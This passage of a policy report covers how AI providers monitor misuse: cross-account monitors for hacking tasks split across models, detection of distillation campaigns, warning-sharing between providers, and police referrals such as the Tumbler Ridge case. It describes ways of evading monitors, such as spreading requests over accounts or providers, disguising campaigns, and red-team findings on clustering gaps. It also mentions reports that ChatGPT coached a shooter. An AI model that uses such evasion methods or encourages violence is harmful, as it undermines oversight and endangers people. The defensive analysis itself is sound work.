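3. The system assigns it to the nearest cluster of similar earlier conversations, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores the conversation with its score, drops duplicates and ranks the rest by suspicion.
5. If the request's own score is high, or the cluster has collected enough evidence, a language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to refuse it.

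Suppose the system reviews any request scoring above 0.7 (all numbers here are invented). It also reviews a cluster once three entries score at least 0.4 each and 1.4 in total. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. None gets a review by itself, but they add up to 1.5. When a fourth account sends a related request that scores only 0.3, the language model reads all four together. The rule resembles the cumulative sum described earlier, except that it adds up scores by subject instead of by account.

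The language model is instructed to give more weight to similar steps in different sessions than to repetition within one session, and not to refuse requests merely for mentioning software vulnerabilities. Even so, it might refuse a student's request partly because of what three strangers asked, and the student would have no way of knowing that.

### How well the cross-account monitor worked

For the test, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which one AI model divides a hacking exercise into narrow tasks and gives them to other models. They hid 50 such attacks in ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions, with either 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. They ran the test five times, each with fresh harmless traffic. Both monitors used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Recall here is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one request,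 and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which it refused at least one.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
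| 100 times | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At 100 times the traffic, the cross-account monitor reached 85% recall with fewer than half the standard monitor's false positives. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier, after 25.4 harmful steps instead of 37.2. Part of that gain comes from the higher recall, because the calculation counts missed attacks as caught at the very end.

Response times barely changed for about 99% of requests. The system compares each new request with the average of each cluster instead of with every earlier request, and it rarely uses the language model. The few requests sent to the language model take noticeably longer.

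The advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, although the table doesn't show this directly because the false-positive rates differ between the two traffic levels. A likely reason is that more traffic includes more innocent requests that resemble any given attack. Even the harder test had one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones, whereas the earlier example of a provider with 10 million daily sessions had one in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 1.47%, that provider would refuse something in about 147,000 innocent sessions a day. The harmless traffic in the test also probably included few professional security testers, who are the customers most likely to end up in a suspicious cluster.

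For two months, six testers with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters tried to defeat it, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that related requests sometimes landed in neighboring clusters, so the monitor didn't combine the evidence from them, and that ambiguous entries stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems. The monitor also unexpectedly caught people trying to talk the model out of its restrictions, because they reused variants of the same wording across accounts. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

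To cluster accounts, the provider has to store text from many customers. That rules out customers with zero-retention contracts, unless the provider can use scores and embeddings instead, and even those may reveal something about the original text.

### Linking accounts by their questions alone

A cross-account monitor of this kind relies on combining faint signs of harm. A campaign to copy a model may show none, since a math problem is harmless no matter how many accounts send one. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, asks whether a provider can find such a campaign when payment and network data don't connect the accounts and their queries are the only evidence.

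Khilar's monitor works on a week of traffic at a time. It turns each account's prompts into a topic profile and subtracts what would be normal, judging by the previous four weeks. The remainder is a list of numbers that describes how the account differs from ordinary traffic. If *u* and *v* are the lists for two accounts, their similarity is

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|),

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |*u*| is the length of the list as an arrow. Take invented lists with two numbers, for math and chemistry. The accounts (6, 2) and (3, 1) have a similarity of 1, because they differ from normal in the same direction, even though one differs twice as much. A chemistry student at (0, 5) has a similarity of only 0.32 to either. The monitor picks out the accounts that most nearly share a direction and scores them as a group.

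Some group will always have the highest score, even in a week without a campaign, because ordinary users coordinate too. Hundreds of students work on the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users, a limit Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the barrier is the score that the top innocent group exceeds in only 1% of weeks. If that score is 3.2, the monitor will miss a campaign that scores 2.9, however many accounts it uses.

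The barrier is hardest to overcome when innocent users sometimes behave exactly as the campaign does. Suppose such a group appears in a share *π* of clean weeks, and the monitor detects the campaign in a share *p* of the weeks when it is active. The monitor can't tell the two apart, so it also raises a false alarm in a share *p* of the weeks with the innocent group. This alone produces false alarms in *πp* of all clean weeks. If the limit is *α*, then

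*p* ≤ *α*/*π*.

With a limit of 1% and an innocent lookalike in 5% of weeks, no monitor that relies on prompts alone can catch the campaign more than 20% of the time. This could make it hard to detect proxy services that forward real customers' requests, since their prompts may be indistinguishable from other customers' prompts. Khilar cites a September 2026 Anthropic report about one service that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Khilar didn't simulate such a service.

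### What the query monitor caught

Khilar developed the monitor on public chatbot conversation logs, then froze the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks. Each simulated campaign had 50 colluders (accounts belonging to the campaign), which together sent about 1,640 prompts a week. Each colluder sent no more prompts than a typical user. The table compares three versions of the monitor. One gives more weight to accounts that differ greatly from normal, one uses only the direction of the difference, and one scores up to 20 groups a week instead of one. The figures are percentages of weeks.

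| | Size-weighted | Direction only | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in clean weeks | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Simple campaign caught | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Campaign mixed with ordinary prompts caught | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Benchmark run from ten accounts flagged | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Benchmark run from three accounts flagged | 88% | 34% | 93% |

All three versions caught simple campaigns in at least 86% of weeks, with a false alarm rate about twice the intended 1%. In earlier weeks, monitors that examined one account at a time had caught almost none of these campaigns. The version that considers only direction did clearly better against disguised campaigns, catching them in 50% to 96% of weeks depending on the setting. All three versions almost always missed the most carefully disguised campaign.

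Disguising a campaign makes the answers it collects less useful for training. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected, and those from campaigns that escaped detection improved the model at most 42% as much as those from a simple campaign. The result rests on one small model and one math test, so a real competitor could lose less by disguising its campaign.

The benchmark rows are a more immediate problem for a provider. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a company choosing between AI models may well run one from several accounts. The monitor can't distinguish this from copying, because it detects groups of accounts asking about a subject ordinary users seldom ask about.

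The results also come from unusually favorable populations. Each test window held between 64 and a few hundred accounts, and 14% to 50% of them were colluders. When Khilar tested larger populations in which colluders were at most 2.5% of accounts, no version caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near 1%. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February report would be 2.4% of a million accounts.

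In these larger populations, the campaign often still stood out from the other accounts, but the size-weighted monitor no longer picked the right accounts to score. There are more than 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 accounts from 10,000, so it can't try them all. The version that scores up to 20 groups found most campaigns when Khilar set its threshold using the test data, which a real provider couldn't do. With a threshold set in advance, its false-alarm rate was at least 5%.

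Khilar's data come from consumer chat, not API traffic. The logs identify users only by a scrambled IP address, which merges people who share a connection and splits people who change theirs. The study also left out accounts with few prompts, which a patient copier would probably use. API customers may coordinate more than chat users because their software sends the same kind of prompt all day, and this would raise the barrier, but only providers have the logs needed to check.

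### Thresholds go out of date

Khilar first set the thresholds once, using data from early weeks, so that they would give false alarms in 1% of clean weeks. In later weeks, the false alarm rate was 12%. A provider checking weekly would have expected about one false alarm every two years but got about six a year. Some users in the later weeks were more extreme than any in the early weeks, and the general mix of topics had changed.

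Innocent coordination also increased. Khilar measured it by comparing the strongest pattern shared among accounts with the strongest one left after shuffling prompts randomly between them. In the development weeks, the real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one, so users were barely more coordinated than chance. In the later 17 weeks, it was 2.22 times as strong. A new model release could plausibly have a similar effect at an AI provider, as thousands of honest customers test it in the same week.

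The remedy is to keep updating the thresholds, using whole past weeks. Shuffling accounts or prompts to generate artificial clean weeks destroys the innocent coordination that the thresholds have to allow for, even though it gives unlimited data. Thresholds set on shuffled data would look fine in testing and then produce constant false alarms.

Updating makes a campaign harder to detect if it is already growing during the weeks used for calibration, because the monitor then treats it as normal. In Khilar's test, this cut the direction-only version's detection rate from 98% of weeks to 32%, and the other versions did worse. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen set of old weeks beside the updated one and investigating when they diverge. An automatic version of that comparison caught only 3% of the growing campaigns, so for now a person needs to make it.

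Evidence can also accumulate over several weeks. If *D* is the average evidence per week that a campaign is present, measured in natural logarithms, the best possible test needs about

ln(1/*α*)/*D* weeks.

With *α* at 1%, the numerator is 4.6, so a campaign with a *D* of 1.5 takes about three weeks to detect and one with a *D* of 0.3 takes about fifteen. A disguise that leaves some difference from ordinary users therefore delays detection but doesn't prevent it.

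### Combining identity with behavior

Behavior is far more useful for finding a campaign's accounts once the provider knows a few of them. Suppose a shared payment card connects 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts. The provider can then look for the accounts that behave most like those 15, instead of searching for an unknown group. Khilar tested this in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. Starting from 30% of the colluders and adding the 50 most similar accounts recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign.

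The test conditions were favorable because Khilar knew how large the campaign was, set thresholds using the test data, and started with 15 accounts that were all colluders. Only 35 colluders were left to find, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts must have been innocent. A provider that suspended the whole list would wrongly suspend at least 15 customers, so it should treat the list as accounts to investigate.

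Investigators can also start from a behavioral alarm. In Khilar's development weeks, the size-weighted monitor flagged only 12% to 31% of the colluders, but at least 94% of the accounts it flagged were colluders. Investigators could then compare those accounts' cards, sign-up dates and internet addresses with everyone else's. The Shanghai exchange also started with behavior, finding groups by their orders and then looking up who the members were.

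A shared address range and similar questions are strongest as combined evidence when few innocent accounts match on both. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 innocent ones share an address range with a known campaign and 5,000 innocent ones ask questions similar to the campaign's. If the two traits were unrelated, only about five innocent accounts would have both. The actual number would be higher, because colleagues in one office share an internet connection and work on the same subjects.

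## Sharing warnings between providers

An exchange or AI provider can link accounts only within its own records, but some schemes leave part of the evidence in another organization's. Suppose a trader buys call options on 50,000 shares of a company. These give the trader the right to buy the shares at a fixed price, so they gain value when the share price rises. The trader then quickly buys enough shares to push the price from $20.00 to $20.40, sells the options, and sells the shares as the price falls back.

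| Market | Purchase | Sale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange | 30,000 shares at an average of $20.20 | Average of $20.10 | −$3,000 |
| Options exchange | Options on 50,000 shares at $0.80 per share | $1.00 per share | +$10,000 |

The stock exchange's records show a customer who lost $3,000, which does not look much like manipulation. The options exchange's records show a profitable trade that lasted a few minutes, but not what moved the price. In 2019 a New York jury found the trading firm Avalon FA liable in a case where the SEC had accused it of moving stock prices to profit on options, among other tactics.

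Cerisano's alleged trades all involved one fund, so a regulator could collect them by the fund's symbol. In this case the symbols differ, and a surveillance system must also work out how strongly each option depends on the share. Many systems can't do this. In *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance*, Andrew Adams, who heads trade surveillance for Europe and Asia at the Royal Bank of Canada, says most systems were built for one instrument, desk or venue at a time.

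### How exchanges and banks share information

FINRA can check for such schemes because it monitors US trading in both stocks and options, using the Consolidated Audit Trail. A cross-market rule can convert options into the number of shares that would gain or lose the same amount. In the example, each option gained half as much as a share, so the rule would count the options as 25,000 shares. FINRA can then use the rule to look for traders who profit from a price move they caused.

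FINRA's data don't cover futures or foreign markets. The Intermarket Surveillance Group, which dates from the early 1980s, fills part of this gap. Its members, exchanges and self-regulatory organizations from many countries, agree to share surveillance information. If the trader had used futures in Chicago instead of options, the stock exchange could have asked the futures exchange who held large positions that day. In January 2024, the SEC cited this arrangement when it approved funds that hold bitcoin, because the exchanges listing the funds and the Chicago exchange where bitcoin futures trade are all members. But a member has to suspect something before it asks, and a customer's $3,000 loss is unlikely to prompt a request.

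Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law, lets financial institutions share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Suppose bank A has a customer who receives small transfers from 30 strangers and forwards everything to an account at bank B. If both banks have registered with FinCEN, A can ask B about that account, and B may reply that its owner withdraws the money in cash the same day. Each bank then decides whether to keep its customer. They can also file a joint suspicious activity report.

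The banks must keep the information confidential and use it only for purposes the rules allow. The law protects them from lawsuits over the disclosure, including claims that they should have told the customer. Under FinCEN's guidance since 2020, a bank can share information before it has concluded that the activity is money laundering. Sharing is voluntary, so a bank that is asked for information can decline to answer. Brokers can also take part, but AI companies can't, because they aren't financial institutions.

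### How misuse moves between AI providers

A customer banned by one AI provider can open an account with another the same day. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) summarizes a report by The Information that Google has become the main target of Chinese developers who copy models, after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down. This may be an example of abuse moving from one provider to another, but the site labels the story a rumor, and Google's models were new, so copiers might have wanted them anyway.

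An abuser can also use several providers at once. In the earlier example of a cross-account monitor, three related requests scored 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and their total passed the review threshold of 1.4. If the abuser sends them to three different companies, each company sees one ambiguous request and doesn't review it. One model could write the code while another fixes its errors, and neither provider would have a record of the finished program.

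AI providers have no equivalent of FINRA, and pooling everyone's prompts would be too intrusive. The Intermarket Surveillance Group and section 314(b) are therefore more realistic models. In both, companies keep their own records and share selected facts.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The main channel so far is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as narrowly scoped to national security and public safety. It covers three categories:

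- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).
- Threats, such as the people or groups trying to gain unauthorized access to a model, and the technical signs of their activity.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including improving monitors, testing models and preparing for incidents. None expressly mentions deciding whether to accept a customer, which section 314(b) allows banks to do with shared information. The agreement is therefore better suited to improving each company's defenses than to keeping a particular abuser out. Ordinary fraud also seems to fall outside its scope, although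 a fraudster can change providers as easily as anyone else.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*, its members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for prompts that could serve either a researcher or an attacker. The Forum says the sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no figures for warnings sent, accounts found or attacks prevented, so outsiders can't tell how often the channel produces useful warnings.

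Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms. The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies that aren't members, which would help because an abuser can otherwise choose one of them.

### The September 2026 advisory on model copying

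Governments can pass on warnings too. After the White House accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale copying in April 2026, it promised to share information about the attacks and help companies coordinate. A commentary in Lawfare called the promised actions underwhelming.

On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a more detailed warning, a joint advisory on copying by Chinese AI companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed many of the American models that each had allegedly copied. They said the companies spread requests across providers so that no single provider would notice, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. The targets included Grok, whose developer, xAI, is not one of the Forum's six members.

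The advisory gives providers several signs to look for:

- A subscriber uses far more than the subscription price would normally buy.
- A new account runs at its maximum from the start, when most customers build up gradually.
- An individual's account sends as much traffic as a large company.
- Several accounts have similar registration and payment details, a sign reported in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

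All of these can have innocent explanations. A company that moves its software from one provider to another may well use its new account heavily from the first hour. The advisory is also public, so copiers can read it and increase their use of new accounts gradually over a week.

The agencies recommend quietly giving suspected copiers worse answers, because a copier who knows about the change can work around it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an innocent customer would get the worse answers too, with no way to find out. Khilar's query monitor, described earlier, usually flagged companies that ran a standard benchmark from several accounts. If the provider secretly weakened its answers to them, they would get false test results and might choose a competitor, and they would not know to appeal, as they could with a ban.

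The agencies also call on companies to compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. SecureWorld points out that the agencies don't say who should organize this or what legal protection participants would need. Outsiders also can't easily assess the evidence for the accusations. The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed the copying, and a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations.

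In October, two members of Congress proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards against copying by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary exchange of ideas and models among developers. Companies that share warnings need the same definition, because otherwise one may report a customer as an attacker when another would consider that customer legitimate.

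### What to put in a warning

| Shared item | What the recipient can do with it | How long it stays useful | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identifiers, such as an email address or card | Find the same customer | Until the abuser gets new ones | High |
| Network indicators, such as internet addresses | Find traffic from the same proxy service | Often days or weeks | Medium |
| Hashed prompts | Find identical text | Until the wording changes | Low to medium |
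| Descriptions of methods | Write a new rule or fix a weakness | Often months | Low |

Account identifiers are the most direct way to find someone, but sharing them reveals to a competitor who the customer is and that another company suspects them. Hashing the identifiers gives little protection, because a recipient with its own list of email addresses can hash those and look for matches. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. It protects customers who appear on only one list, but not a customer whom one company listed by mistake and the other also serves.

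A network indicator is weaker evidence. If a provider receives the address of a proxy server and finds 200 of its own accounts using it, 40 of them abusive, a match identifies an abusive account 20% of the time. That is above the 10% threshold for human review in the earlier example but well below the 60% threshold for suspension.

Sharing hashed prompts catches an abuser only if they repeat the text exactly, because changing one word produces a completely different hash. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and says variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Sharing embeddings instead would catch many variations, but the companies would need to use the same embedding model, and the embeddings would reveal roughly what the customer asked about.

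Sharing descriptions of methods avoids most of these problems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing internal reasoning that OpenAI withholds from customers. Another provider can test its own models for the same weakness without learning any customer's name. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July, so other companies that relied on the public account would have been exposed for almost three months. A private channel can be faster and can include details that would be dangerous to publish.

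Providers should therefore share methods routinely but share identifiers only in serious cases that a person has confirmed. A new Canadian platform applies a similar standard to fraud prevention, which is separate from trade surveillance and transaction monitoring. Telecompaper's *Canadian telcos, financial firms launch shared fraud intelligence exchange* reports that banks and telephone companies use the platform to exchange confirmed fraud intelligence.

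### Antitrust law and industry-wide bans

AI providers compete with each other, so sharing information about their customers can raise antitrust problems. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, which can include an agreement among competitors not to serve someone. Sharing the address of a proxy server is fairly safe, and in 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Sharing data on customers' spending would be riskier, and so would agreeing to ban everyone on a common list.

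Copying is the most delicate case because the suspected abuser is usually a competitor. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have a commercial interest in keeping out companies that sell similar models for less, so a shared list could exclude a startup that had only compared their models with its own. The Forum says its system ensures antitrust compliance, but its executive director asked Congress in June 2026 for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

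An existing law may help providers share warnings about hacking. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) points companies to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which under certain conditions protects companies that share signs of cyber threats, and which contains an antitrust exemption. But the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and it isn't clear that a dangerous chemistry question would count as a cyber threat. The Act also lapsed in October 2025 before Congress revived it for a few months, so it is an unreliable basis for a permanent arrangement.

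Even legal sharing can lock innocent people out of the whole industry. The provider in the earlier example wrongly banned up to 3,650 customers a year, but they could still use other providers. If six such providers automatically copied each other's bans, up to 21,900 innocent customers a year would lose access to all six. A seventh provider might then see six bans against one person and treat them as six independent judgments, even though five providers had copied one reviewer's mistake.

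An industry-wide ban should also require stronger evidence than a ban by one provider. In the earlier example, the harm of wrongly suspending a customer was 60 and the benefit of suspending an abuser was 40, so the provider should act when the probability of abuse is above 60%. Suppose losing access to every provider raises the harm to 300, while keeping the abuser out everywhere raises the benefit only to 100, because some abusers will find another tool. The threshold is then 300/400, or 75%.

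A company that receives a warning should treat it as a reason to open a case, and should act only on what it finds in its own logs. Each warning should name the company that made the original judgment, carry an expiry date and be withdrawn everywhere if an appeal succeeds. AI companies would like the broad protection from lawsuits that section 314(b) gives banks, but that protection would deprive wrongly listed customers of one of their few remedies. A law could limit it to companies that follow these rules.

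### Models that nobody monitors

Some AI models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. A person who runs one on their own computer sends no API traffic, so there is no company to detect misuse or receive a warning. A stock manipulator cannot work in isolation like this, because the scheme requires a market where other people trade.

This gap matters most when an open-weight model is good enough for the task. Many open-weight models can write a convincing phishing email, so banning a fraudster from every commercial provider may do little more than inconvenience them. For the most difficult hacking, an abuser may still need the latest commercial models. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, puts the US industry's lead over other countries at six to 12 months. If open-weight models are about that far behind, shared warnings can keep a new capability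 away from known abusers for perhaps a year.

Copying could shorten that time. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can then misuse the copy if its developer releases it openly. Detecting a copying campaign early therefore also helps against other misuse, though how much it helps depends on how much the copied answers speed up a competitor's work.

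The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, so many users rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model. A hosting company that offers the model over an API receives the prompts, so it could join a warning network and monitor prompts much as the original developer would. A company that only rents out the chips usually can't read its customers' prompts.

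## Referring suspicious customers to the authorities

A provider can ban a customer and warn other companies, but only the authorities can search a home, question a suspect or order another company to hand over its records. Passing them a case is called a referral. Financial firms must follow legal rules on when to make one and what to include. AI providers mostly decide for themselves, and in the best-known case OpenAI decided not to refer a user who killed eight people in a Canadian town eight months later.

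### What financial firms have to report

Article 16 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires trading venues and firms that professionally arrange or execute trades to send their national regulator a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) once they reasonably suspect that an order or trade could be insider dealing, manipulation or an attempt at either. They don't have to prove intent, and the duty covers cancelled orders, which spoofing relies on. The UK kept the same duty after leaving the EU.

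If the suspicion arises only later, for example when a takeover announcement makes an earlier purchase look odd, the firm can report then but must explain the delay. It must also keep a five-year record of the activity it examined but decided not to report, with its reasons, so a regulator can check those decisions as well as the reports.

The United States has no STOR, so a broker that suspects manipulation files a suspicious activity report (SAR) under anti-money-laundering law, on a form that includes a box for market manipulation. In the February 2021 episode that his first broker caught, Cerisano bought about $72,500 of shares, far above the $5,000 minimum for a SAR. The broker very probably had to file one, but the law forbids revealing whether it did.

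| | STOR (EU and UK) | Broker's SAR (US) | FINRA referral (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable suspicion of actual or attempted market abuse | Broker knows, suspects or has reason to suspect illegal funds, a crime, evasion of reporting rules or no lawful purpose | No fixed legal test |
| Deadline | Without delay once the suspicion forms | 30 days after detecting the facts, or up to 60 if there is no known suspect; a phone call at once if urgent | None |
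| Recipient | National regulator (the FCA in the UK) | FinCEN | Usually the SEC, sometimes another regulator or the police |
| Contents | Standard form: reporting firm, orders or trades, reasons, suspect, supporting material | Standard form with a written narrative | FINRA's analysis and evidence |
| Telling the customer | Forbidden | Forbidden | No comparable ban, though FINRA keeps its reviews confidential |
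| Protection from liability | EU law excludes liability for the notification; UK law protects disclosures made on reasonable grounds | Immunity from civil lawsuits over the report | Courts generally treat FINRA's regulatory work as immune |

FINRA refers a case when the suspect is outside its authority, as Cerisano was, usually after substantial investigation. In an insider dealing review, it asks the company for a timeline of the deal and the names of everyone who knew about it, then asks those people whether they recognize any of the traders. It made 1,729 referrals in 2025, about seven per working day. The SEC thus gets a modest number of cases from an organization that has already seen trading across the whole market, and the AI industry has no equivalent organization.

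### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and management decided not to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI banned the account. Its head of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was then its test for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

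On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother. She also killed five students and an education assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Police said about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI met officials from the provincial government the next day and did not mention the account. The Post Millennial, a partisan outlet citing the province's statement, reports that OpenAI waited another day before asking its provincial contact to connect it with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted its investigators after the attack, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). OpenAI apparently had to ask for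 an introduction during a murder investigation, whereas a London broker who suspects a trade already knows where to report it.

After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI also discovered that the shooter had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for finding banned users who return had missed it. The ban in June had therefore not stopped the user, just as closing Cerisano's first brokerage account had not stopped him.

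No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?* reports that police had previously seized firearms from the shooter over mental health concerns. If so, officers who received OpenAI's information could have combined it with their own. But the weapons used in the attack reportedly included a gun that police couldn't trace, and officers might have visited the house in June 2025 and found nothing.

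The eight months between the ban and the attack also make it hard to say that OpenAI's reviewers misapplied the test. There may have been no imminent plan in June. In that case, the reviewers applied the test correctly but the test was too narrow, and a more careful review would have reached the same decision.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September (The New York Times, 2026). The survivors argue that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the account.

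Later that month, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant a new law or one already before Parliament (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

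### OpenAI's criteria and its 200 referrals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how a conversation can reach the police:

1. Automated tools flag a conversation or account.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, including earlier behavior, and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case.
3. Investigators assess the overall risk of an escalated case using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioral experts if it is difficult.
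4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The wording of the test has hardly changed since June 2025, but OpenAI now needs less evidence to meet it. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of the violence. O'Leary wrote in February that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated system. OpenAI hasn't published the structured criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much vaguer a threat can now be and still meet the test.

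OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, or a little over two a day, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It doesn't say which countries the cases came from or how many led to arrests. It also doesn't say how many referrals it made in earlier quarters, so outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria raised the number.

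OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The other story is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

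The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the referral left out evidence that could matter to the prosecution or the defense. The model's replies can change what a violent sentence means, for example if the model had just suggested writing a thriller or had encouraged a real plan. A provider also has an interest in leaving out replies that make its product look bad. A referral should therefore include both the user's messages and the model's replies, much as a report on spoofing needs the purchases as well as the decoy orders.

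### Other referrals, and what they are about

Anthropic has also reported a user to local police, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Its monitoring software flagged a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. An employee read the chats, and the company judged the threat credible. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony in Florida. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

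That remark suggests how a referral can go wrong even if its wording is accurate. People write in diaries about things they would never do. The charge doesn't settle whether she would have attacked anyone, because the alleged crime is making the threat.

Most known referrals concern threats of violence in consumer chat, where one person types into their own account. A few come from other areas. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had coordinated with the authorities and notified affected organizations after finding that hackers had used Claude to break into computer networks. It also shares technical signs of model copying with authorities, though that isn't the same as asking the police to investigate a customer.

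AI companies seem more hesitant to report users over biological weapons. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it might notify law enforcement in egregious cases, but it has reportedly banned accounts over bioweapon queries without telling the authorities. Many people who ask about dangerous viruses are students or novelists, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI should have reported these users without seeing the conversations.

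A test of imminent risk also works poorly in these cases. A person who wants to make a weapon may need many months to get from the first question to anything they could release, and by the time the danger is imminent, they may no longer need the model. In the earlier example, a suspected plan for a mass poisoning was worth reporting even at a probability of 1%. A provider that follows that reasoning would refer suspected weapons projects sooner than ordinary threats.

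### When the provider sees only a business

A referral from API traffic is harder to write. Suppose a company runs an online support service on a provider's model. The company's software sends the model a message from a user who says they have a gun and know when a former colleague leaves work on Friday. The provider's monitor flags the message, and a reviewer considers it serious.

| What the police need | Consumer chat | Application built on the API |
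|---|---|---|
| The person | Email address, phone number, perhaps a payment card | At most a code for the user |
| Where they are | Internet address of their own device | Usually the address of the company's server |
| What they wrote | The whole conversation | Whatever the company's software passed on |
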